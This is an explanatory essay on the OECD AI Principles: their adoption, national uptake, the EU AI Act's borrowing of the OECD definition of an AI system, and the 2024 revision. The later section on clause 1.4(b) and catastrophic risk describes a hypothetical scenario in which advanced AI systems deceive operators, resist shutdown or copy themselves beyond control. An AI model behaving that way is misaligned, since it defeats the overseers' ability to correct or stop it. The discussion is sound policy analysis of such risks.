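# The OECD AI Principles adopted under Angel Gurría: influence, revisions and criticism

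## What was adopted in 2019 and how national strategies used it

The OECD AI Principles are ten principles on how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and on how governments should support and govern it. They make up the main part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two governments signed up to it in Paris on 22 May 2019. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly rich, democratic countries (36 in 2019, 38 now) that compare policies and agree on common standards.

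Angel Gurría, a former finance minister of Mexico, was Secretary-General of the OECD from 2006 until mid-2021, so the drafting, adoption and first two years of the Principles fell within his term. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024 under his successor, Mathias Cormann.

### Drafting and adoption

According to Gurría (2019), Japan started the debate in 2016 as president of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, and the OECD then took up the subject. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, universities, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Gurría told an audience in Barcelona that February that the OECD's job was "to help countries define the rules of the game". The committee turned the group's output into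 a draft and approved it in mid-March, and ministers adopted it two months later. A year from first decision to adoption is quick for a text that three dozen governments have to agree on, and it probably helped that the text was not legally binding.

The signatories were the 36 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs, noted at the time that they included the United States but not China or some EU countries, among them Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus.

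The first five principles are the values-based ones, and they concern everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI ("AI actors" in the OECD's vocabulary). The other five are recommendations to governments. In the OECD's 2019 wording they come to this:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality and the protection of natural environments.
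- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for a human to decide.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand its outcome. Those whom it affects badly should be able to challenge it.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage of a system's life.
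- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the principles above.
- 2.1, research and development: governments should consider long-term public investment in research and open datasets, and encourage private investment.
- 2.2, a digital ecosystem for AI: governments should foster access to data, technology and infrastructure, and ways of sharing knowledge.
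- 2.3, an enabling policy environment: governments should review their rules and consider controlled settings in which developers can test systems.
- 2.4, skills and work: governments should equip people to use AI and ensure a fair transition for workers.
- 2.5, international co-operation: governments should work together on the Principles, on technical standards and on comparable measurements.

Much of this promotes AI as well as restraining it. Even under item 2.3, the only one on regulation, governments should adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "should consider" appear throughout the text and led to the later complaint that it is vague.

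### Legal status

The OECD's Council, where member governments sit, can adopt either a Decision or a Recommendation. A Decision is legally binding on all members except those that abstain, and it can contain specific obligations and monitoring mechanisms. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects governments to "do their best" to carry out. Non-member governments can make the same commitment, and the OECD calls all governments that do so Adherents.

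The AI Recommendation is soft law, so no court can enforce it and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. The 2019 text gave firm instructions only to the OECD's own digital committee, which had to develop practical guidance, provide a forum for exchanging information and report to the Council on implementation within five years.

The Principles are not binding, but soft law can still matter a good deal. When the OECD (2019) announced them, it pointed to its Privacy Guidelines, which are also non-binding and underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. In the same announcement, Gurría predicted that the Principles "will be a global reference point for trustworthy AI". Five years later, when the OECD (2024) announced the revised text, Cormann said that they "are a global reference point for AI policymaking".

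The OECD is assessing its own work here, so the claim needs to be checked against what governments did. A government can cite the principles as a reference point and still do what it had already planned. There is much better evidence that governments cited the principles than that they changed their plans because of them.

### Uptake from 2019 to 2026

The Principles had their first success within weeks, when G20 leaders meeting in Osaka in June 2019 welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. The G20 is the main forum of large economies, both rich and emerging. It includes China, which is not an OECD member, so the endorsement extended the Principles' reach. Gurría told the leaders that they were affirming an AI "centred on people" (OECD Observer, 2019). Like the original, the G20 version is not binding.

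Adherence grew more slowly than the totals suggest. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Colombia and Costa Rica had become OECD members since the adoption, so only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine were new Adherents. The European Union became the 47th in May 2024. The Commission had sent the text to the member states on 19 April, and according to the Council of the EU's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), their delegations had examined it by 23 April without raising any reservation. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. The Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts it among ten non-member Adherents, which brings the total to 48. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in late November 2026, but 48 appears correct.

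Some governments have had a practical reason to adhere to the Recommendation. The Global Partnership on AI, an international body for research and projects on responsible AI, partnered with the OECD in July 2024. Countries must adhere to the Recommendation before joining the partnership, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. By the OECD's timeline, Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, eight months after adhering. Adherence therefore partly reflects the wish to join the partnership, and it is a poor measure of what a government does at home.

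In February 2020 the OECD launched the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website built around a database of national AI policies. Twice a year it invites a contact point in each participating government to report new policies. In its implementation report, a five-year review of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024, of which the 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. According to the OECD's latest description, the database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

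### Did the Principles shape national policy?

The Adherents and the EU had reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about 7 each for the other 23 jurisdictions. This difference is weak evidence that adhering had an effect, because most Adherents are rich countries with more AI policy to report, and they have closer ties to the office that collects the reports.

The OECD also sorted the initiatives under the headings of its own Principles. It found more than 300 related to principle 1.1, about 290 to 2.1 and 400 to 2.2, and repeatedly concluded that Adherents were making progress in implementation. The headings are so broad that almost any AI policy fits under one of them, including policies that predate the Principles and so were not made to implement them. The OECD's examples include the French Digital Republic Law of 2016, under transparency, and an Estonian language-technology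 programme that began in 2018, under the digital ecosystem.

An independent attempt at the same kind of sorting had a different weakness. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, matched 74 types of requirement found in AI rules around the world to the five values-based principles. In May 2024 the OECD moved its passage on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, so they had to redo the matching. The share of requirements under accountability rose by eight percentage points, to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, although no government had changed a rule. A method this sensitive to where a passage is placed can describe what laws have in common, but it cannot show where they came from.

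Explicit use is better evidence. In the 2024 implementation report the OECD named governments that had built the Principles into their own documents:

- Korea, in its national strategy, its ethical standards for AI and its plan for trustworthy AI.
- Italy and Türkiye, in their national strategies.
- Lithuania, which took over some of the Principles in its strategy.
- Japan, which referred to them in the work of its AI councils and in draft guidelines for business.
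- The United Kingdom, whose white paper on AI governance "aligns directly" with them, in the OECD's words.

Denmark and Ireland used the Principles in guidelines for the public sector. Much of this evidence comes from governments' own answers when the OECD asked how they were implementing its text, and they had little incentive to say that they weren't. Not every government replied, and on one question for which the OECD gave a figure, seventeen responded.

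The national documents give a more mixed picture. The Turkish government wrote its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) because its Eleventh Development Plan had identified AI as a critical technology and the president's programme for 2021 had ordered two government bodies to write a strategy. The strategy's six priorities are training experts, research and entrepreneurship, data and infrastructure, regulation, international co-operation, and the transformation of work and institutions. The two bodies derived these from national policies and needs "along with the AI strategy recommendations of international organizations", which the executive summary does not name. Each of the OECD's five recommendations to governments has a counterpart in the strategy, including the controlled test environments of recommendation 2.3, which appear as regulatory sandboxes.

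The Turkish list of values is further from the OECD's. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Turkish National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* summarises the principles as proportionality, security, impartiality, privacy, transparency, accountability, data sovereignty and governance. Security, transparency and accountability are OECD headings, and impartiality and privacy are close to principle 1.2. Data sovereignty and proportionality have no equivalent in the OECD text, though proportionality is a principle of the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that governments were negotiating in the same year. The Turkish drafters seem to have worked from several international texts, including the OECD's.

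The OECD's influence is harder to show in Italy. The OECD says the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021) implements the Principles. But the chapter on the programme's foundations opens with a section titled "The anchoring: an EU centred AI", and in the version on Docs Italia, a site for Italian public documents, the ministries wrote that Italy aimed to fit the programme into the European approach. The 24 policies range from doctoral places and research chairs to help for companies that hire science graduates and temporary exemptions from existing regulations. Most would fit under the OECD's headings, but they would also fit under any other framework's. The ministries did use OECD data, including research statistics from OECD.AI in their comparison of Italy with Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

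For EU countries, the rival explanation is strong. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reviews a separate scheme, which the Commission and the member states agreed in December 2018 and which encouraged every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019. According to *AI Strategic Program*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, Italy's economy ministry set up its expert group on a strategy in 2019, at about the time the OECD was finishing its text. That spring the Commission's expert group also published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which, like the OECD's text, call for transparency, safety, fairness and accountability. If an Italian or Lithuanian strategy contains those words, they alone are not enough to tell which document its drafters used.

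Several governments outside Europe had also started early. In his Barcelona speech, three months before the OECD adopted the Principles, Gurría mentioned strategic plans in China and France, a strategic council in Japan, an American executive order and a ministry for AI in the United Arab Emirates. Japan had also helped start the OECD's work, so when it later cited the Principles, it was partly citing its own ideas.

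Most of the 41 governments would probably have written an AI strategy anyway, and the Principles probably gave some of them a checklist and a shared vocabulary. That is a real effect, but smaller than the OECD's word "implementation" implies. Showing a larger one would require drafting papers, or officials willing to identify a clause that changed because of the OECD text.

The OECD's influence is easiest to trace where other institutions copied its wording. Most entries on the OECD's list of official documents that cite its AI work draw on its statistics, definitions or joint projects. One exception is a 2025 World Bank handbook, which advised governments that building on guidelines such as the Principles could help harmonise AI governance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, quoted the OECD's definition of "AI actors" word for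 word in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. EU legislators aligned their legally binding definition of an AI system with the OECD's.

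## How the OECD definition of an AI system entered the EU AI Act, 2019 to 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from a chapter on general-purpose models, it applies only to what its Article 3(1) defines as an "AI system". The wording is very close to the definition that the OECD adopted in November 2023. This is the clearest case of OECD language on AI entering binding law, but it is less clear that the OECD led and the EU followed, because several of the shared phrases appeared in EU drafts first.

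### Four versions of the definition

The OECD wrote its first definition for the 2019 Recommendation. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act with its own definition. The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

| | OECD, 2019 | Commission proposal, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "software" built with a technique from Annex I | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
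| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What it does | makes outputs | "generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same as OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same, plus content | the same, plus content |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "the environments they interact with" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
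| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | not mentioned | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | not mentioned | not mentioned | systems vary in it | a system "may exhibit" it |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal adopted the OECD's idea of a system that produces outputs for human-defined objectives, but added a list of techniques. Annex I named machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* promised a "single future-proof definition of AI", and Article 4 would have let the Commission update the list as technology changed. The list gave developers something definite to check, but it was so broad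 that an ordinary statistical regression in a spreadsheet might have qualified.

The legislators dropped the annex. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, keeps machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as examples but omits the statistical methods.

### Why the OECD changed its wording

The phrase "human-defined objectives" did not fit the newer systems well. A programmer gives a chess engine an explicit goal, but developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and any further aims it acquires come from the data. *What is AI?*, an OECD post summarising its guidance on the new definition, explains that the engineers may not know what these implicit objectives are. Despite the change in wording, the OECD holds that a system's objectives always originate with a human, even if some systems develop sub-objectives.

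The OECD uses "infers" more broadly than is usual in machine learning, where inference is the step at which a finished model turns an input into an output. The OECD also includes the building stage, at which developers or an algorithm derive the model from data. In the phrase "from the input it receives", input can be training data or a user's prompt, but also knowledge, rules and code that people put into the system.

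The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, which produces output such as text and images. It replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and to match other international texts. The old contrast between "real" and "virtual" was a poor one because a virtual environment, such as an online shop, is also real.

The reference to adaptiveness covers systems that continue to learn in use, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD considers this highly significant for regulators. The results of a safety test at release may no longer hold once the system has changed, so regulators would need assurance about every future version under every possible stream of data. Automated testing during adaptation can partly ease this problem. A system that never changes after release can still be an AI system, because the definition does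 not require adaptiveness.

The OECD (2024) published its full guidance on the definition, an explanatory memorandum, on 5 March 2024. By then the EU had settled the text of the AI Act, so the memorandum could affect only how people would interpret the Act.

### Who influenced whom

The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 but left most of the Recommendation's text for the full review due in 2024. The OECD says it saw a "window of opportunity" to keep the Recommendation relevant. The EU was then in the last stage of negotiating the Act, and observers linked the revision to it. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* presented the revision as made in anticipation of its use in the Act. CR-online, in *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, also expected the EU to adopt the wording.

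The EU's negotiators seem to have waited for the OECD to finish its new definition. The OECD's digital committee approved the draft on 16 October 2023, and its Council adopted it on 8 November. According to iubenda, a company that sells compliance software, the EU received the wording in mid-October but had not yet put it into its bill when the OECD made it official. The European Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the Act that December, and Article 3(1) uses the new wording.

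But some of the wording in the OECD's new definition had already appeared in EU texts. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper, shows that the Commission's 2021 definition already included "content". The member states' negotiating position of December 2022 described a system that "infers how" to achieve its objectives. The Parliament's position of June 2023 contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The Parliament had itself gone back to the OECD's 2019 text for "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy".

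The wording went from the OECD to the EU, back to the OECD with changes, and then into the Act. The two bodies are hard to separate completely, because 22 EU member states belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work. The OECD's main contribution in 2023 was probably agreement on a definition rather than the wording itself. The United States, Japan and other governments outside the EU had also accepted the OECD's version, which gave the EU negotiators a reason to stop arguing about their own.

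The final EU text still differs from the OECD's on autonomy. Both OECD versions put autonomy in a separate second sentence. The 2019 version described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", while the 2023 version says they "vary in their levels of autonomy". The EU kept the 2019 phrase but moved it into the main sentence of its definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accordingly treat autonomy as a necessary condition. Like the OECD, they treat adaptiveness as optional.

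Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a limit that the OECD's definition lacks.

### A chatbot, a spam filter and a spreadsheet

The 2019 OECD definition did not clearly cover chatbots built on large language models. Their objectives are only partly human-defined, and a poem or a summary is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. They could arguably be included because the model produces text by predicting one word after another. A chatbot easily meets the 2023 definition because it infers from a prompt how to generate content. It also meets the autonomy condition of Article 3(1), since nobody specifies its answer in advance.

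A spam filter trained on labelled e-mails is an AI system under all three texts, even if it stays fixed after training. People define its objective, it predicts whether a message is spam, and the prediction changes what happens in a mailbox. The filter also infers in the sense of the 2023 definition, because it learns from examples which features mark a message as spam. The Commission uses this example to illustrate supervised learning.

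The word "infers" changed how the definition applies to a simple spreadsheet. Suppose a shop's stock sheet displays "reorder" whenever fewer than 20 items are left. Read literally, the 2019 definition covers the sheet because it runs on a machine, the shopkeeper defined its objective, and "reorder" is a recommendation. Only the sentence on autonomy suggests otherwise, and it sets no minimum level of autonomy. The sheet most naturally falls outside the 2023 definition, because the shopkeeper, not the system, worked out how to get from the stock count to the output.

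Article 3(1), read with Recital 12, leads to the same result with more certainty. The Commission lists standard spreadsheet software without AI features as an example of basic data processing, which is outside the Act. A spreadsheet with thousands of interlocking rules is a harder case. The OECD accepts human-written rules as input and counts systems that reason from them as AI, and the Commission includes expert systems too. At some point a large enough set of rules, with software to reason over them, becomes an expert system, but neither definition identifies that point.

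### Does the definition draw a line?

One objection to the definition is that "infers" and "varying levels of autonomy" are matters of degree, so developers cannot use them to determine where ordinary software ends. *What is AI?* largely concedes this, accepting that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. The OECD says the breadth is deliberate. It argues that a simple system can still be risky, even if its safety is easier to establish, and that governments can add criteria to narrow the definition for a particular purpose.

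That is a reasonable reply for a non-binding Recommendation, where a doubtful case has few consequences. It is less reassuring in the Act, where the same words determine whether a company has legal duties. The legal scholar Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most initiatives on AI have been ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

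The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final text on 29 July. The guidelines rely on the OECD's memorandum, which the Commission cites for the distinction between a system's building phase and its use phase. The Commission also reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, much as the OECD had.

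The autonomy requirement excludes very little under the Commission's guidelines. It rules out systems that work only with full manual involvement, but a program that receives its data by hand is still independent enough if it then produces an output that nobody has controlled or exactly specified. Much ordinary software would pass that test, so the definition distinguishes AI from other programs almost entirely through the word "infers".

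Here the Commission goes beyond the words of the Act. It accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and excludes them anyway, because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. The exclusions include:

- machine-learning models that only speed up an established calculation, for example by approximating cloud processes in a weather simulation;
- programs that use classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer;
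- simple predictors, such as one that takes last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. It also excludes a simple predictor from the definition if a basic statistical rule could do as well, even if the predictor technically uses machine learning. These criteria give sensible answers in easy cases, but a developer could not have derived them from Article 3(1), which mentions neither age nor performance.

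The Commission and the OECD use almost the same definition of an AI system but seem to reach opposite conclusions about chess programs. The Commission leaves out classical heuristics, and its example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method of searching through possible moves and replies on the assumption that both players choose their best option. The OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of an AI system that reasons without learning, and attributes its good moves to its ability to reason about how the game might continue. Deep Blue was a far more powerful program of the same kind as the Commission's example. The Commission's own list of qualifying AI techniques even includes "search and optimisation methods".

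More is at stake in credit scoring, where the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Banks have long used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate whether borrowers will repay. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in the passage on excluded optimisation methods. A bank could read the passage as exempting its scoring model, or as covering only software that makes such calculations faster.

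The Commission's best defence is that meeting the definition does not by itself create duties. It expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, since the duties attach to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few cases that call for transparency. A spam filter, for example, is an AI system, but its provider will usually have nothing to do. This answers most of the worry that the definition is too broad. It does not help with simple systems in high-risk uses, where falling outside the definition removes the duties altogether. The OECD's remark that a simple system can still carry risk therefore counts against the Commission's exclusions.

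The guidelines do not offer certainty either. The Commission rejects any automatic test or exhaustive list and wants each system assessed on its own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 3(1). The Commission also plans to revise them as new cases arise, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*.

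### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of obligations for high-risk systems the regulation's most consequential change. Many of the rules that depend on the definition have therefore not yet taken effect.

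The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the Act's definitions. According to its recitals, it added definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger ones, and narrowed the term "safety component" because the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than was justified. The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) appears to have stayed the same. Recital 12, which explains that definition, is unchanged, according to *Recital 12*, a legal information page checked against the EU's consolidated text. To reduce the reach of its law, the EU adjusted narrower categories and kept the definition it shares with the OECD. This is roughly how the OECD had suggested that governments use the definition.

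### Other laws with the same wording

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, also used the OECD definition in its binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 2 of the convention follows the OECD's 2023 text more closely than the AI Act does, reproducing it almost verbatim, including the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness.

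In the United States, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, defines an "artificial intelligence model" in similar terms, as one that infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Californian text omits adaptiveness and the list of outputs. The law's main duties apply to a narrower category, "frontier" models, which it identifies by the computing power used to train them.

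A common definition is useful because a company that sells the same product in Paris and Sacramento can start from one description of it, even if courts in the two places come to interpret that description differently. But a legislature that borrows the definition does not adopt the OECD AI Principles by doing so. The OECD wrote the definition "for the purpose of this Recommendation", to say what the Principles are about, and it contains nothing on fairness, transparency, safety or accountability. A parliament could use the same definition in a law that exempts AI developers from liability. The EU committed itself to the Principles separately, by adhering to the Recommendation in May 2024.

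## The May 2024 revision and the question of catastrophic risk

The OECD wrote the Principles more than three years before ChatGPT launched, and by the five-year review governments were worried about systems the drafters had not had in mind. Ministers adopted a revised Recommendation on 3 May 2024, when Cormann was Secretary-General. Unlike the 2023 revision of the definition, this one changed all ten principles, although the only change to principle 2.5 was to replace "metrics" with "indicators".

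### What ministers changed

In the 2024 implementation report, the OECD had judged the old text "fit for purpose overall" and proposed specific updates, many of them in response to generative AI. The table compares the 2019 wording with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (1.1) | "protecting natural environments" | the same, plus "environmental sustainability" as a goal |
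| Heading of 1.2 | "Human-centred values and fairness" | names the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy" |
| Safeguards (1.2) | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", also against misuse and unintended uses |
| Disinformation (1.2) | not mentioned | AI actors should address it "while respecting freedom of expression" |
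| Explanations (1.3) | plain information on "the factors, and the logic" for people whom a system affects badly | plain information for everyone affected, also on "sources of data/input", but only "where feasible and useful" |
| Risk management | under safety (1.4) | under accountability (1.5), with "responsible business conduct" |
| Risks named | "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" | "harmful bias", human rights including safety, security and privacy, labour rights, intellectual property |
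| Regulation (2.3) | "an enabling policy environment" | "interoperable governance", with co-operation across jurisdictions |

Some of these changes mainly shift emphasis. Principle 1.2 already covered privacy, and the new heading only makes it more visible. The passages on disinformation are new. The OECD was concerned that realistic synthetic content could distort public debate and harm democratic processes, so ministers also added to the safety principle a clause on protecting "information integrity" where technically feasible.

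The 2024 revision of principle 1.3 expanded the explanations people should receive but weakened the commitment to make them plain. Under the 2019 wording, a person refused a loan by a bank's system should have been able to challenge the refusal using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 wording extends plain explanations to everyone affected and adds the sources of the data. Developers should also describe a system's capabilities and limitations. But the bank is now expected to give the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful". The refused applicant should still receive enough information to challenge the output, but ministers dropped the requirement that it be easy to understand.

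The OECD moved risk management because it applies to all the values-based principles, not only to safety. It added intellectual property because generative AI had caused disputes over unlicensed training material. "Responsible business conduct" includes working with suppliers and users to manage risks, and the OECD also had investors, hardware makers and rights holders in mind. "Interoperable" governance means national rules should be compatible, not identical. Ministers added this as more governments were writing their own rules.

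### Principle 1.4(b)

Clause 1.4(b), which has no counterpart in the 2019 text, is the clause most relevant to advanced AI. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", for safely overriding, repairing or retiring an AI system "as needed" if it threatens to cause "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour".

According to paragraph 51 of the implementation report, the OECD proposed clause 1.4(b) in light of discussions on the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It called this a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom had held in November 2023, and at the summits then planned in Korea and France. Ministers did not put the phrase into the Recommendation. Someone who reads only the adopted text could take 1.4(b) for an ordinary product safety rule, since it applies to a hiring tool that rejects women as much as to a frontier model that evades its operators.

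Clause 1.4(b) sets a low threshold for when it applies, since a risk of "undue harm" is enough, as is "undesired behaviour" without any harm. The accountability principle addresses "AI actors", but 1.4(b) leaves open whether the developer, the company that deploys the system or a public authority should be able to shut it down. It also does not establish when anyone has to do so.

The phrase "as appropriate" further weakens principle 1.4(b). In paragraph 51 the OECD had described a need for mechanisms and qualified the remedy only with "as needed", but the adopted text has both qualifiers. The background note that the OECD publishes with the Recommendation describes systems that can be stopped "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words. Read literally, 1.4(b) would allow a developer to leave the shutdown entirely to another AI system, although principle 1.2 calls for human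 oversight.

### What the revised text leaves out

Critics concerned with extreme risks can point to five omissions in the revised Recommendation. It does not mention catastrophic risk or frontier models. It sets no capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. It does not require testing before release, and it does not say when a developer should stop building a system.

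Two passages come close to covering the last two points. The definition of an AI system's lifecycle includes a phase in which developers "test, evaluate, verify and validate", but this describes what developers typically do. Under recommendation 2.3, governments should consider controlled environments for testing systems and scaling them up, as a way of helping products to market. Neither passage makes release depend on the result of a test. The lifecycle definition also places the decision to retire a system in "the operation and monitoring phase", when the system is already in use.

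Few critics have directly addressed the OECD's wording on this point. Most write about international AI governance in general and mention the OECD in passing, if at all. The most relevant is Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led the OECD's strategic foresight unit until 2022 and, according to his OECD profile, belongs to its expert group on AI Futures. He now runs a programme on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

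*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) lists the OECD's work among the main efforts at co-operation, along with those of the UN, the G7 and the AI safety summits. It calls these efforts together "currently insufficient for managing possible scenarios in which AI systems have rapid, transformative effects". The main dangers it describes are that people could use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens and that autonomous systems could escape human control. It gives a small chance that systems posing such dangers will arrive within a few years.

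Their remedy supplies almost exactly what the OECD text lacks. They proposed a treaty with a safety protocol that would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to global public safety:

- Systems of negligible risk would need no international rules.
- Systems of manageable risk would need a licence, which could depend on safety evaluations by outsiders and on protection of the model against theft.
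- Developers could build and run systems of the next tier only in a joint international laboratory.
- No one could develop a system of unacceptable risk until adequate safety measures existed.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also identified a difficulty that 1.4(b) does not address. The advanced systems they fear most might deceive their operators, resist attempts to shut them down, or copy themselves faster than the operators could stop them. A financial market might depend on such a system so heavily that switching it off would also do damage. The OECD clause treats the ability to override a system as a mechanism that a developer can install, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that ability for such systems.

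Other writers make related complaints about the form of existing agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, observes that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or "broadly-defined principles". Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favoured a broad convention with specific obligations where states already agree. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wanted the EU to lead a new body dedicated solely to preventing such outcomes. These writers argue for something stronger than soft law, so rewriting the Principles would not satisfy them.

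OECD Watch, a civil society network, has criticised the wording of a related OECD text, the guidance for companies on due diligence in AI. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the network found the guidance useful but complained that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The complaint resembles the one about the Principles, since both concern a general duty to manage risks without a full account of what the risks are.

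### Doubts among the Adherents

Some governments had raised the issue before ministers adopted the revision. The OECD sent the Adherents a questionnaire in December 2023. According to paragraph 83 of the implementation report, some of them recommended assessing whether the Principles apply to frontier and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), and stressed the need for regular reviews. According to paragraph 87, one Adherent wanted more work on how effective the Principles are, particularly against the risks of frontier AI, as well as further standards and assurance techniques. Several others thought the Principles insufficient without measures such as regulation. The OECD did not name these governments.

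The OECD did not carry out the assessment in its report either. It came closest when it concluded that, in three of its own papers on generative AI, the Principles had "proved to be a relevant and comprehensive framework". That conclusion is about how well the Principles organise an analysis, whereas the Adherent had asked whether they reduce the danger.

The questionnaire is weak evidence of how seriously governments took catastrophic risk. Only seven respondents answered the question about the main risks of advanced AI, and most of them chose cyber threats and disinformation. They had to pick five risks from a prepared list, and the question concerned obstacles to "national and regional goals". When the OECD asked about policy priorities, respondents also rated the alignment of AI systems with human values as important.

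### Is general wording enough?

One defence of the Principles is that they already cover catastrophic dangers without naming them. If a model gave a terrorist group real help in making a pathogen, its developer would plainly have fallen short of both principle 1.4(a), under which systems should pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" even under foreseeable misuse, and principle 1.2, which now calls for safeguards against intentional misuse. The list of risks in 1.5 begins with the word "include", so it does not rule out biological weapons by leaving them out. General language also stays applicable for longer, whereas a threshold that experts chose in 2024 might have looked arbitrary two years later.

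This is right but incomplete, because the word "unreasonable" is vague. Before the misuse happens, a developer who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and one who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance can both claim to follow the Principles. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to stay below one in 10,000 a year. No such figure exists for AI, and it would be hard to calculate. Even without one, ministers could have said that developers should decide in advance what level of danger they will not accept.

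*Evolving with innovation*, posted on the OECD's blog on 20 May 2024 by Karine Perset, Čorba, Iida and Plonk, offered a different defence. Perset had headed the OECD's AI unit during its early work on extreme risks. The post argued that the Principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cyberattacks, misuse and breaches of privacy. The OECD handles "hypothetical scenarios" in other ways, for example by studying likely developments in the medium term. The four considered this restraint a strength because it kept the Principles actionable.

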